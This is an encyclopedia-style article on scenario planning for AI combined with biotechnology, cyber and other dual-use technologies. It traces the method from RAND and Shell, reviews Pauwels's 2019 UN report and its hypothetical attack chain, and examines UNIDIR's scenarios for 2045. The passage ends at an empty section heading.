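# Scenario planning for artificial intelligence combined with other dual-use technologies

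## Scenarios, dual-use technologies and prevention

Scenario planning for artificial intelligence (AI) and other dual-use technologies is a field of policy research in which governments, United Nations bodies and research institutes describe several possible futures and test present decisions against each of them. A dual-use technology is one that can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Examples include biotechnology, cyber tools, robotics, nuclear systems and AI itself. Researchers use the term "AI convergence" when AI combines with another technology so that each changes what the other can do. Scenario planning aims to identify what harms and benefits such combinations could bring, and what governments could do beforehand.

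American defence analysts developed scenario planning during the Cold War, and the oil company Shell made it famous in the 1970s. The United Nations University applied it to AI and the UN's own work in 2019. In June 2026 the UK Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which sets out five possible futures.

### Why one forecast is not enough

A forecast gives the probability of a defined event by a given date, such as a 10 per cent chance that a named accident happens before the end of 2030. A prediction is a claim that the event will happen, with no probability attached. A scenario is a structured, internally consistent account of one plausible future, with no claim that it will happen. Scenario planning means building several scenarios and testing decisions against them. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a Government Office for Science handbook for British officials, uses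 "internally consistent" fairly narrowly to mean that the story contains no event that its own logic rules out.

Most forecasting models extend past trends. The user can vary an assumption, such as economic growth, to get high, middle and low results, but the model's description of how the whole system works stays fixed. That is often good enough for a single technology over a few years. It suits convergence badly, because convergence changes how the system works. For example, the trend in how long biologists took to develop a drug before AI took over part of the work is a weak guide to how long they will take afterward.

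Uncertainty also compounds when an outcome depends on several factors. Suppose there are four independent factors, and a forecaster is 80 per cent sure of the value of each. The chance that all four turn out as expected is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent, so the best single guess is more likely wrong than right. When technologies change one another, the factors are not independent, and the probabilities can't be multiplied in this way.

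Pierre Wack, the economist who directed Shell's scenario work, made the classic case against relying on forecasts. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argued that forecasts are right most of the time because the world mostly does not change, so managers trust them until a major shift, when they fail. One of his examples is from the summer of 1981, when the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1 per cent the following year, but it shrank by 1.8 per cent. However, Wack was criticising forecasts that project a single outcome. A forecaster who gives probabilities acknowledges uncertainty, and anyone can later check those probabilities against events, which nobody can do in the same way with a scenario. But a probability forecast cannot cover an event that nobody thought to define.

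The Government Office for Science goes further and separates risk from deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown and more data or calculation will not settle the matter. That description is probably too strong for some of the questions at issue. For example, an experiment can considerably narrow the uncertainty about uplift, the increase in a person's ability to complete a task with AI compared with without it. The experiment would not do the same for uncertainty about how rival states would react to a high uplift figure.

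### Possible, plausible, probable and preferred

Futures researchers sort ideas about the future into classes, which they often draw as a cone that widens away from the present. *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) gives the usual definitions. Possible futures might happen, given knowledge we do not yet have (Voros's example is warp drive). Plausible futures could happen on our current understanding of physical laws and social processes. Probable futures are likely, usually because current trends point to them. Each of these classes contains the next, and a single projected future, the continuation of business as usual, is at the centre. Preferred futures are those people think ought to happen. They can fall into any of the other classes, since somebody can want a future that is barely imaginable.

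All of these classifications are judgements made today, and they change over time. The Apollo 11 Moon landing passed through most of the classes, from preposterous to projected, before it happened. Scenario planners work mainly with plausible futures. This class is wide enough to include unwelcome surprises, but what counts as plausible depends on someone's judgement of what current knowledge allows.

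In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) collected more than 400 full and partial definitions and found that scholars' long-standing complaints about the lack of a shared definition were exaggerated. The shared core is that scenarios concern the future and outside forces, are possible and plausible, take the form of a story or description, and come in sets whose members are meaningful alternatives to one another. The last point is the easiest to forget. One vivid story of an AI-assisted catastrophe may be a scenario in the everyday sense, but planning requires alternatives to compare it with.

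### From RAND to Shell

Accounts of scenario planning usually begin with Herman Kahn, who studied nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the American military. According to Spaniol and Rowland, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the film term "scenario" for Kahn's hypothetical stories because "screenplay" did not sound dignified enough, and Kahn liked that it emphasized storytelling over forecasting. Other RAND staff were acting out crises in the 1950s. In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, Goldhamer and Speier (1959) described a procedure for studying foreign affairs that their division had spent five years developing.

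Businesses began to adopt scenario planning at the end of the 1960s. In *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, Fosbrook (2017) found from company archives and planning literature that many corporate planners had by then concluded that their firms had invested millions in preparing for futures that never arrived. Energy firms, for example, had expanded into chemicals and nuclear power because of growth forecasts and ended up with chronic overcapacity. According to Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*, Shell's first studies of alternative futures date from 1967 and drew on the Hudson Institute, which Kahn had founded after leaving RAND. Shell tried scenario planning as an experiment in 1971, extended it in 1972 and recommended it to the whole group in 1973.

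Shell's reputation rests on having prepared its managers for that crisis, though not for its timing. Wack's team worked out that Iran's oil reserves would grow for about five years and then fall, and concluded that Iran would stop expanding production and push for higher prices. The analysis was good, but it is weaker evidence for scenario planning than its fame suggests, because the best-known account comes from the man who ran the programme and there is no comparison with what Shell would have done otherwise. Fosbrook argues that by the mid-1980s scenarios owed much of their standing to the personal authority of the people who presented them.

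### Four forms of scenario

The oldest form of scenario is the written narrative. It starts from present conditions and describes step by step how a particular future comes about, sometimes with invented headlines or a day in the life of an ordinary person. Wack advised writers to first identify what is already settled, which he called predetermined elements. For example, heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges means high water at Benares some days later. Critical uncertainties are the remaining factors that greatly affect the outcome and whose future values are unknown. Separating the two in a narrative lets readers find the step at which somebody could have intervened. One weakness of narratives is that they can persuade through detail alone.

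A two-axis matrix gives four futures from two critical uncertainties. *The Futures Toolkit* has a workshop group of at least eight to twelve people list what is driving change, rate each driver for importance and uncertainty, and keep at least ten that score high on both. The group writes each of these as an axis between two opposite extremes, then crosses two axes that are independent of each other. Wack's first attempt, in France, crossed the supply of natural gas (large or small) with the rules of the French oil market (liberalised or unchanged). He was dissatisfied because crossing two obvious uncertainties produced obvious and conflicting strategies that managers could not use. When technologies converge, the axes may also not be independent. If one axis is progress in AI and the other is progress in biotechnology, the two may well rise together, which would make two of the four futures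 hard to believe.

Morphological analysis can handle more factors. Analysts list the possible values of each factor and remove the combinations that contradict themselves. With *n* factors of two values each there are 2ⁿ combinations, so four factors give 16. The analysts compare the factors two at a time rather than judging each combination as a whole. Four factors form six pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, so there are 24 to check for contradictions. For example, "anyone can download the most capable AI models" contradicts "one company controls all access to them", and ruling out that pair of values removes four of the 16 futures. The analysts then choose a few of the remaining futures to write up, as the British government did for its 2030 scenarios. The procedure does not estimate how likely each future is.

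A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which participants respond to a fictional crisis as it unfolds. The organisers open each stage, called a move, with new information about the crisis. Tabletop exercises descend from the RAND games, which Jones (1985), in *On Free-Form Gaming*, also calls crisis games because they typically involve an intense confrontation with little time. Goldhamer and Speier saw the games as useful for teaching, trying out strategies before real events test them, and finding research questions. *The Futures Toolkit* adds that role-play works particularly well when people take parts unlike their own jobs, such as officials playing businesses. An exercise is evidence about how people decide under pressure, but it is not evidence that the crisis would occur, since the organisers write the crisis into the script.

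Scenarios of any form become useful when planners test a proposed policy against each one. Maharjan (2025), in a policy brief for the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs, recommends that governments do this and calls it wind tunnel testing. Planners hope to find a robust policy, one that performs acceptably in all the scenarios considered, though it may be best in none. They can also choose early-warning indicators, which are observable signs that events are moving towards a particular scenario.

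### Dual use and convergence

"Dual use" has had several meanings. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) write in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, a study from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, that the American Office of Technology Assessment coined the term in the 1990s for technologies that underlie weapons of mass destruction and also have peaceful purposes. Export-control officials use it for anything with civilian and military uses. A broader sense, which also covers crime and political manipulation, is the one that fits AI.

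An automated laboratory shows what convergence adds. An AI model could propose experiments, robots could carry them out, and the results could improve the model's next proposals. The model may be a biological design tool, which is trained on biological data to predict or design molecules or biological systems. A team working on a vaccine could test far more candidates in a month than people could by hand, but someone with a harmful aim would gain from the same speed. Boulanin and colleagues cite an experiment in which generative AI, of the kind used to look for medicines, designed new toxic molecules. A design is still a long way from a weapon, because the person who holds it must obtain materials, make the substance and use it, and could be stopped at each stage.

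In *AI Convergence*, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns on dangers from AI, uses the title phrase to describe how AI amplifies the dual-use nature of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber technology. The phrase does not always imply danger. Maharjan describes a Korean "AI convergence system" that combines medical, quarantine and spatial data to forecast outbreaks of infectious disease.

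Convergence can do harm in three separate ways, and they call for different remedies.

*Wider access* means that more people can do something that used to take rare skill or a team. Boulanin and colleagues cite a case that the AI company Anthropic reported in August 2025, in which criminals used its model Claude to plan and carry out parts of a data-theft and extortion campaign.

*Greater possible harm.* AI can increase the worst harm that an already capable actor could do, by raising the scale of an operation or making a new kind of harm possible. A state laboratory needs no help with access, but it may gain a great deal in this way.

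*Failures can spread* when a fault or attack in one system causes trouble in another, sometimes without anyone intending the second harm. Boulanin and colleagues imagine a large cyber incident in a country whose citizens no longer trust official information, so the government struggles to contain calls for retaliation against a suspected state. The Future of Life Institute describes how cyberattacks on arsenals and AI-generated disinformation during a crisis could extend the chain to nuclear forces. These chains are based more on reasoning than on observation, and this effect has the least evidence of the three.

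A rough formula helps distinguish them. Let *N* be the number of people able to attempt some harm, *p* the chance that any one of them tries and succeeds in a given year, and *H* the damage from one success. Expected harm per year is *N* × *p* × *H*. Wider access raises *N*, and uplift can raise *p* as well. Greater possible harm raises *H*. Because the terms multiply, doubling both *N* and *H* quadruples expected harm. Spreading failures fit the formula badly because the damage from one event depends on the state of other systems, and an accident can start the chain without anyone attempting harm.

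### Preventing an event and limiting its damage

Prevention policy covers measures taken before a harm occurs to make it less likely or less severe. Some measures aim to prevent the event itself by lowering *N* or *p*. In synthesis screening, for example, makers of synthetic DNA and RNA check what customers order and who they are, so that they can stop a dangerous order before delivery. Other measures, such as stocks of protective equipment, spare control systems or a tested plan for making vaccines quickly, limit damage by lowering *H*. These count as prevention policy if they are in place beforehand, even though they take effect only after something has gone wrong.

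The choice of preventive measure depends on the effect it must address. Screening customers may stop a newcomer with bad intentions, but it does little about a state that makes its own materials and nothing to prevent an accident at a legitimate laboratory. Protective equipment helps in all three cases if it was bought for that kind of harm. Keeping systems separate is the natural measure against failures that spread, for instance by leaving no automatic link between a warning sensor and a decision to use force.

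All of these measures have drawbacks, and with dual-use technologies one of them is lost benefit. A rule that delays a dangerous order by a week also delays a vaccine team's order. Early-warning indicators can partly reduce this problem, since a government can prepare a burdensome restriction now and bring it into force only when the warning signs appear. This works for harms that build up slowly enough to give warning. If the harm is sudden, a restriction that waits for signs would come too late, so the government has to decide in advance whether to impose it and accept the lost benefits.

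## The United Nations University report of 2019

In 2019 Eleonore Pauwels argued that states should work together through the UN to identify possible harms before warning signs appear. In her 76-page report, *The new geopolitics of converging risks* (Pauwels, 2019), she asked how the UN and other bodies through which states cooperate could better anticipate and prevent the risks of AI convergence. Pauwels was a research fellow at the United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching body, in 2018 and 2019, according to a biography from the SSRC, an American social science council. The UN Digital Library dates the report 29 April 2019, but the university's own page gives 3 January.

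Pauwels covers the combination of AI with affective computing (programs that read people's emotions and respond to them), cyber technology, biotechnology, robotics and additive manufacturing (3D printing). In the report, she analyzes current trends, describes scenarios of opportunities and risks, sets out principles for using the technologies responsibly, and proposes a foresight team inside the UN. Her shorter articles from the same months contain a worked scenario and concrete examples of the benefits.

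In an interview with The Global Observatory, *Artificial Intelligence and the Work of the UN* (2018), Pauwels explained her interest in combinations by saying that AI in itself is just a form of enhanced computation, and that what happens when it meets other technologies is what matters. Other researchers had similar ideas. Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin (2019), in *Bio Plus X*, a SIPRI report from March, examined arms control for biology and the technologies converging with it. In May, Surber (2019), in *Managing the risks and rewards of emerging technologies*, called for breaking up the "silos" that separate nuclear, cyber, biological and autonomous weapons in policy. Pauwels tied the subject to the UN's prevention agenda, its work to avert crises, and proposed an institution to go with it.

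### Famine, disease and conflict

Pauwels did not see convergence mainly as a threat. Four months before the report, her article in the United Nations' magazine, the *UN Chronicle*, gave examples of what AI was already doing or might soon do for prevention (United Nations, 2018).

The Famine Action Mechanism, which the World Bank was building with the UN and other partners, was the most ambitious of them. Deep learning systems (programs that find patterns in large amounts of data) from Microsoft, Google and Amazon would detect when a food crisis was about to turn into a famine, and the mechanism would link the warning to funding for dealing with the causes. The link to funding is probably more valuable than the detection, because a warning does little good if donors start raising money only after they receive it. The mechanism was still unfinished in 2018, so Pauwels could describe its design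 but not its results.

Diagnosis was further along. Pauwels wrote that algorithms were diagnosing retinopathy, an eye disease that diabetes can cause, among patients in rural India, where eye doctors are scarce. The study she cited developed and tested such a system on retinal images from people with diabetes in several ethnic groups. It is good evidence that a program can read the images, but it doesn't show that village patients who test positive get treated. She added that the same kind of algorithm could look for signs of cancer in genetic data and help researchers design blood tests.

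Her third example, the company Zipline, was already using autonomous drones to fly vaccines and other medical supplies to rural hospitals in Africa. This is the simplest of her examples of convergence, because AI and robotics together replace a slow journey by road, and a hospital can easily tell whether the service works.

The claims about conflict are harder to assess. *The UN and Prevention in Era of AI* (2019), a Think UN blog summary that quotes the report at length, presents Pauwels as saying that AI convergence could help to prevent human trafficking, reduce civilian casualties, and "anticipate and mediate conflicts", given enough technical and political preparation. She also expected algorithms to help human experts combat hate speech and investigate forgeries, election fraud and violent crime. The nearest working example in the *UN Chronicle* article was a project by UN Global Pulse,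 a UN data initiative, which used machine learning to monitor how extremist violence affects hateful speech online. This could help a UN team notice rising tension, but none of the systems she described mediates, which requires the confidence of both sides. Adoption was still a problem nearly five years after Pauwels's report. The United Nations University's *Governance of AI* page lists a January 2024 report on how the UN could cope with the difficulties of adopting predictive technologies for conflict prevention.

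Pauwels discussed benefits and harms together. She thought affective computing could improve medicine and teaching for people who get little of either. The same article describes a talking doll, My Friend Cayla, that sent children's voices and emotional data to the cloud, which led to a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission and a ban in Germany. American lawyers were using emotional analysis to look for remorse in videos of testimony. The Global Center on Cooperative Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Capture Technologies in Violence and Conflict Prevention* describes a similar problem for the UN, in which a system that combines cameras, biometrics and emotion recognition can classify people's behaviour as normal, abnormal or harmful. Officials might buy it to get early warning of violence and then use it to control the population they meant to protect. Pauwels worried that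 the UN would struggle to monitor such abuses, since private companies owned nearly all the data and understood the algorithms better.

### A chain of four stages

In May 2019 Pauwels introduced the report to a wider public in a World Economic Forum article, *From drone swarms to modified E. Coli*. The article begins with a demonstration in which researchers deceived skilled doctors by altering hospital CT scans to show cancers that did not exist. Pauwels calls manipulating data to deceive "data poisoning", and she imagines it as the start of a longer attack.

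In the first stage, intruders corrupt the instructions in an automated biotechnology supply chain, which spoils stocks of essential medicines. They then misuse an automated laboratory to obtain a harmful organism, and spread it. Finally, they fill social media with false warnings about the medicines people would need.

Pauwels complained that separate bodies govern most of these fields without understanding well how the technologies interact. She did not assign the stages to particular authorities, but doing so makes her point clearer.

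| Stage | Who would normally watch for it | What they might see on their own | Where somebody could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted laboratory data | Cybersecurity staff, medicine regulators | A computer fault or a bad batch | Checks that data and instructions are authentic; product tests before release |
| Harmful organism | Biosecurity authorities | Possibly nothing, if the laboratory's records look normal | Checks on customers and orders; human approval of remotely ordered work |
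| Spread | Health, farming and water authorities | An outbreak of unknown origin | Disease surveillance, early treatment and protective measures |
| False messages | Communications regulators, social media companies | Another health rumour | Fast and accurate information from a source that people trust |

Each sign has an innocent explanation when an official sees it alone. A medicine regulator who finds a bad batch will order a recall, but may have no reason to tell the people who watch for outbreaks. The health authority that investigates the outbreak a few weeks later would not know that somebody had deliberately damaged medicine stocks. The difficulty is clearest in the last stage, when an official who knows only about social media would dismiss the warnings about contaminated medicine as false, even though some of the medicine was contaminated. Once that came out, people would have a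 reason to doubt the next official statement.

The same division exists between UN forums. *Cyberbiosecurity* (Mazeaud and Kastelic, 2025), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, looked at how states had discussed digital attacks on biological research. The UN's expert and working groups on information security, which go back to 2004, had touched on the subject only in passing, and members of the Biological Weapons Convention had given it limited attention. Diplomats who know about networks and those who know about pathogens meet in separate forums. Pauwels had tried to connect the two fields herself. Her slides on the UN disarmament office's site, *Cyber-AI-Bio Convergence*, set the biosecurity risks of genetic data beside the cybersecurity risks of theft and falsification. Mazeaud and Kastelic now suggest that states discuss the overlap in the convention's current working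 group.

It is less clear how much the four stages depend on one another. Spoiling a medicine and obtaining a harmful organism take different skills, and doing the first doesn't make the second easier. Pauwels has the attackers succeed at every stage in a few sentences and passes over the practical work between stages, where most of the chances to stop them would arise. She calls the chain "a likely scenario" but doesn't estimate its probability, which falls with every extra stage that has to succeed.

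### Trust as the worst damage

Pauwels thought an attack of this kind would be very costly and could kill people, but she considered the most damaging effect to be the loss of trust in government, emergency data systems, laboratories, food supplies and hospitals. Pauwels (2021) repeated this ranking in almost the same words in *Cyber-biosecurity*, after the pandemic had begun.

Both articles give little argument for the ranking, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. A manufacturer can replace spoiled medicine, and doctors can treat an outbreak if patients come forward and accept treatment. People who no longer trust the health service may do neither. Mistrust can also spread to places that were never attacked. Covert changes to data are hard to detect, so after one proven case every hospital might have to show that its own records were sound, and many could not. In the rough formula for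 expected harm, lost trust raises *H*, the damage from one successful attack. It also increases the damage from later emergencies, including those that nobody caused on purpose.

The ranking is still untested. Deaths and lost trust have no common unit, and Pauwels did not measure how far trust falls after an attack or how long it takes to recover. Her real cases show that false messages can lead to deaths, which is a somewhat different point. In India in the summer of 2018, messages on Facebook, WhatsApp and other services accused certain groups of abducting children, and the panic led to more than 30 deaths. In Myanmar, Facebook posts fuelled hatred of the Rohingya Muslims. As she describes them, neither case needed AI. They suggest that the last stage of her chain was the easiest to carry out in 2019, and that it could do serious harm without the other three stages.

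If the main danger is a loss of trust, a government should spend a good deal on honest public communication and on ways to prove that data are authentic, which would help after an accident as well as an attack. If the main danger is the organism, more of the money should go to laboratory controls and disease surveillance. Pauwels wanted governments and companies to build early-warning systems for forged data and targeted propaganda, and wanted the public to learn more about cybersecurity and biotechnology, but she did not say how to divide a limited budget.

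### States in the Global South

According to Think UN, Pauwels predicted that states in the Global South, broadly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, would be the first vulnerable targets in a new kind of digital conflict. They had older and weaker computer systems, were struggling to build up their own AI and biotechnology, and had little influence over the rules. Stronger states and companies could therefore take data and value from them. In the *UN Chronicle* article she called the extreme form of this "cyber-colonization", in which a powerful state uses AI and biotechnology to understand, and potentially control, another country's population and ecosystems.

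Pauwels also claimed that vulnerable states could become operating grounds for cyber mercenaries and terrorist groups, and that a fragile state could become a liability for its whole region. This claim concerns the danger these countries could pose to others, whereas the first concerns the harm they could suffer, and the two lead to different policies. A country at risk of harm needs help with its own defences and some say over how others use its data. Neighbours who see it only as a source of danger may offer policing and surveillance instead. Pauwels clearly favoured help, and proposed that states form partnerships with countries in the Global South to exchange data, skilled people, technology and security practices on terms that benefit both sides.

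The evidence since then supports the claim about weak defences better than the claim about who would be attacked first. Jeselyn and Trajano (2024), in *Cyberbiosecurity*, found that Southeast Asia in particular was paying too little attention to protecting biological work from digital attack. The best-known targets during the pandemic were elsewhere. Fouad (2024), in *Cyberbiosecurity in the new normal*, lists reported attacks on health bodies, drug companies and researchers in the United States, Britain, Canada, France, India and South Korea. Apart from India these are rich countries, and all six had research worth stealing. Spies target countries that have the information they want, but criminals seeking a ransom, or groups seeking a base, may well prefer a country with poor defences. Pauwels did not separate these motives when she said who would be attacked first.

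Fouad also objects to the field of cyberbiosecurity as a whole. She thinks its researchers concentrate on spectacular future threats seen from the West and neglect present problems such as inequality in global health. If governments respond by guarding biological data as a national strategic resource, scientists in poorer countries may find the data harder to obtain. This criticism applies only partly to Pauwels. Her four-stage chain is the kind of scenario Fouad has in mind, but inequality between states is central to the 2019 report, and in 2021 Pauwels called the digital infrastructure of biotechnology a global public good. Fouad also wants biological information treated as a common good, so the two differ mostly over whether dramatic scenarios help to achieve this.

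### Fear of becoming useless

Pauwels extended the argument from states to individuals. As technology changed work and society, she wrote, large groups of people might fear that they were useless and irrelevant. People with no chance to take part in innovation would lose trust in institutions, and society would become less cohesive. Her concern for wellbeing is connected to the attack scenario because a population that already feels powerless is easier to frighten with false messages.

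Her remedy was a new social contract that included public investment in whatever helps people and communities absorb shocks and adapt to them. This is hard to object to but also hard to test, because she did not say at what level of distrust or by what date these effects should appear. Most of the passage is careful, with words like "could" and "may", but her account of human wellbeing does not justify her claim that the speed of change would "assuredly" produce disruptions that are difficult to mitigate.

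### The Global Foresight Observatory

The main recommendation was a Global Foresight Observatory for AI Convergence. Pauwels describes it as a group of important public and private organisations brought together by a strategic foresight team inside the UN. All of them would use the same method for studying the future. The Observatory would write scenarios for the UN's needs, identify and involve the organisations that matter for each combination of technologies, and develop consistent ways to use innovation for prevention.

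The membership follows from Pauwels's complaint about separate fields. No single ministry or company sees all four stages of the chain, so the people who run laboratories, networks, social media services and health systems would have to think it through together. A shared method would let them compare their results. Suppose a cloud laboratory (one with automated equipment that researchers operate remotely) reports a few strange orders and a health agency reports a few strange infections. Neither would act on its own information, but both might if they had agreed beforehand to treat the two signs together as an early-warning indicator. This example goes beyond her description, and an office that watched for such signs every day would need more staff and more access than one that met to write scenarios.

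The private members are the most useful part of the Observatory and the hardest to recruit. Pauwels had warned in the *UN Chronicle* that large companies might see little value in involving the UN in profitable, proprietary technologies, and that powerful states might prefer to protect their own advantages. A company that reports its weaknesses to a UN body takes a legal and commercial risk, while everyone benefits. The Observatory could overcome this only if it gave members something in return, such as confidential warnings from other members, or if governments required them to take part. States would face a similar choice about whether to disclose their own weaknesses.

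There is no sign that the UN created the Observatory as she described it, but parts of the idea exist in several places. *UN Global Horizon Scanning for Governance and Social Development* (2025) describes a November 2025 session on scanning for emerging developments, which the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) worked on with the UN Futures Lab. The United Nations' *UN Global Risk Report* contains four scenarios. A scientific panel on AI also produced preliminary findings that informed the first UN dialogue of governments on AI governance, according to PRI, a network of investors.

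None of these combines the technologies in the way Pauwels wanted. For the risk report, the UN surveyed more than 1,100 people and organisations in 136 countries. IISD's *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031* lists AI and biological risks among those that respondents thought important and poorly prepared for. But the UN put AI and the breakdown of cybersecurity under technological risks, and biological risks under societal ones, so risks that combine AI and biology could easily be overlooked.

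The UN may lack the will to act more than it lacks foresight. The Millennium Project (2022), a network of futures researchers, asked an expert panel about proposed UN foresight work, and nearly 40 per cent rated regular foresight and global risk reports as very critical for improving that work. According to the same document, few people acted on futurists' warnings about pandemics and global warming 50 years ago. An Observatory would have produced more warnings, but somebody with authority would still have had to act on them.

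### How her expectations had fared by 2026

Pauwels gave almost no dates or probabilities, so nobody can score her expectations as forecasts. Some are still specific enough to compare with later events.

Pauwels was right that attackers would take an interest in biotechnology, but the damage she feared did not follow. In December 2020 IBM researchers exposed a worldwide phishing campaign to steal passwords from staff at organisations that kept COVID-19 vaccines cold during transport. Pauwels suggested in 2021 that the aim could have been to manipulate information about the deliveries, but she had no proof. Governments and companies also accused China, Russia, North Korea and Iran of spying on vaccine research. By Fouad's account, none of these incidents crippled vaccine development or seriously affected the pandemic.

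The clearest case of a digital attack disrupting medicine came in 2017, two years before Pauwels's report, when a self-spreading malicious program called NotPetya reached the drug company Merck. It forced Merck to shut down essential operations for a time and contributed to a shortage of a vaccine against cancers caused by the human papillomavirus. Fouad puts the loss at an estimated 670 million dollars. The case strongly supports Pauwels's view that medicine production is vulnerable to digital attack, but the program hit Merck by accident, and the attack involved neither AI nor a harmful organism.

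In 2025, Mazeaud and Kastelic described deliberate tampering with an automated biological production line as a serious but still hypothetical event. The opportunities for it have probably grown. They cite a count of 51 laboratories at the highest biosafety level, with 18 more under way or planned, and report that robots in cloud laboratories now run experiments without real-time supervision. So the absence of a known case is only mildly reassuring. A successful manipulation might also look like an ordinary production fault.

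Pauwels sometimes did not clearly distinguish demonstrations from attacks. In 2021 she wrote that hacks had already led to the manipulation of patients' scans and DNA sequences, but the evidence she gave was experimental. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University had altered lung scans and caused misdiagnosis in more than 90 per cent of cases, and researchers at Sandia National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, had shown how malicious software could change genetic data. These results are alarming, but they show only that the method works under test conditions, not that criminals or states were using it on patients.

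Pauwels's best prediction, made in 2018, was that powerful states would resist a UN role in governing AI, especially for military uses. By September 2025 the UN had agreed on new bodies for AI but expressly excluded military uses from their remit. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) points out that this leaves the treatment of dual-use technology unclear. The gap is serious for the problem Pauwels described, because a laboratory robot or a program that designs proteins is neither civilian nor military until somebody decides how to use it. National governments had not settled how to manage converging technologies either. In early 2025, researchers for the UK government's *Securing converged technologies* held 16 interviews and a workshop, partly to find out how public policy should do this.

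In the World Economic Forum article, Pauwels called data attacks "the nuclear weapon of the 21st century" and said that control of data was far more important than control of territory. This claim was overstated when she made it, and it has aged worse than her others. Data attacks can cross borders and frighten people far from the target, but they usually do their harm through the decisions people make afterwards, and victims can often repair the damage if they notice in time. One nuclear weapon can destroy a city within minutes. Control of territory also still mattered to states in 2019, when they were fighting over it, as they still are.

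The comparison with nuclear weapons also suggests the wrong remedy. Few states have nuclear weapons, and controls on them depend heavily on guarding scarce material. Manipulating data takes far fewer resources, and Pauwels argued in 2021 that such attacks are easy to engineer and do not require outstanding technical skill. She concluded that governments could no longer rely on controlling physical access to equipment, materials and dangerous organisms, and would need new ways to check that biological data are authentic.

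## Later United Nations scenarios

Pauwels described a single attack scenario. Two later UN exercises each produced several scenarios and published their procedures, so outsiders can check how the scenarios were developed from the source material. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) wrote five scenarios for 2045, the UN's hundredth anniversary, and the Secretary-General's office published four that run to 2050. Both exercises cover security or global risk in general, so AI convergence shares space with migration, trade and food.

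### From 73 factors to five futures

UNIDIR built scenarios to find future threats to arms control and disarmament. Grand-Clément's methodology report from January 2024, *International Security in 2045*, explains how her team built them with 15 core experts and seven others who joined for particular steps. Some knew about disarmament, others about health, economics, climate or emerging technology. Thirteen of the 22 came from the UN's group of Western European and other states, and only one from Africa.

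The team first listed 73 factors that shape the world, in neutral wording ("social cohesion" rather than "low social cohesion"). One of them, "technological convergence", covered the impact of AI convergence.

To shorten the list of 73 factors, each expert rated how strongly every factor directly influences every other, from 0 (no impact) to 3 (strong). This required 5,256 ratings (73 × 72). The experts' answers covered the full range from 0 to 3 on more than 2,200 of them. Workshop participants discussed the 14 pairs on which the experts were most evenly divided, and the project team settled the rest, sometimes after asking particular experts. Software then identified the factors with the most influence on the whole system. The team merged similar ones, accepted the 14 strongest and had the experts vote on another 17, which left 20 factors.

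Technological convergence is not among the 20 factors retained. The closest are "impact of technological innovation" and "technology governance and weaponization". The second began as a question about outer space, and the team broadened it when experts found it too specific. Almost everything the scenarios contain about weaponised AI or biotechnology comes from this broadened factor.

Grand-Clément warns that current affairs affect such choices, and suspects that health care made the short list because the COVID-19 pandemic was just ending. Timing may also have led the experts to put less weight on AI. They gave their ratings in November 2022 and met to discuss them on 1 December, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A group that repeated the exercise now would probably give convergence more weight.

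For each of the 20 factors, the team wrote three to five "projections", or alternative states the factor could be in by 2045, without assigning them probabilities. Ten factors have four projections, seven have three and three have five, so choosing one for each factor gives 4¹⁰ × 3⁷ × 5³ combinations, or about 287 billion. (Grand-Clément lists the same three projections under two factors, probably by mistake, so the true number may differ.) That is too many to read through, so the experts rated the 2,739 pairs of projections from different factors. They scored how well the two projections in each pair fit together, from 1 for inconsistent to 5 for highly consistent, and were to judge logic and ignore likelihood. Where most experts agreed on a rating, the team used that rating rather than the average.

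Software searched for combinations of projections that fit together well and grouped similar combinations, and the team wrote a story around each of the five groups. The method is related to morphological analysis and records degrees of consistency as well as outright contradictions. Because it checks projections in pairs, it can miss sets of three that are compatible two at a time but make no sense together.

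### Technology in the five worlds

The weaponisation factor had four projections, which combine whether states agree on new rules for emerging technologies with whether anyone turns those technologies into weapons. Each projection appears in at least one scenario.

| Scenario | World order | New rules? | Weaponised? | Health systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War and Peace | Two rival blocs and frequent proxy wars | No | Yes | Unprepared and uncoordinated |
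| Waiting for Godot | Companies lead while states lose authority | No | Practically no further | Effective at home, uncoordinated abroad |
| Paradise Lost | Intense wars between states | No | Yes | Unable to respond to crises |
| Fragmented Fault Lines | Several wary spheres of influence | Yes | Yes | Coordinated within each sphere |
| A Modern Utopia | Several cooperative spheres of influence | Yes | No | Coordinated worldwide |

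None of the five stories mentions AI by name. They treat "new and emerging technologies" as a single category, so a reader can't tell whether a weapon combines AI with a drone, a cyber tool or a pathogen. New diseases appear, including a "COVID-35" that states fail to fight together, but nobody causes an outbreak on purpose.

The stories are more useful on the relation between rules and weapons. In Fragmented Fault Lines, states agree on rules but build the weapons anyway, while in Waiting for Godot they agree on nothing new yet hardly weaponise anything further. The restraint in Waiting for Godot is hard to believe, because its states attack one another with cyber operations and information warfare. War and Peace is also hard to reconcile with itself, because innovation has stalled more than at any time since the industrial revolution, yet the two blocs race to weaponise new technologies.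 They could do this only with inventions from before the stall or the few that still appear.

A planner could reintroduce convergence by testing a particular measure, such as an international agreement on synthesis screening, against the five worlds. The agreement would work best in A Modern Utopia, where it is probably least needed. In Fragmented Fault Lines, each sphere might write its own rules, and a customer refused in one could order from another. In Waiting for Godot, a standard that companies enforce themselves might do more than a treaty between weak states. In Paradise Lost, no agreement would hold, and a country would have to rely on its own disease surveillance and medical stocks. UNIDIR did not run this test, but its scenarios are detailed enough to support it.

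### What the workshops made of them

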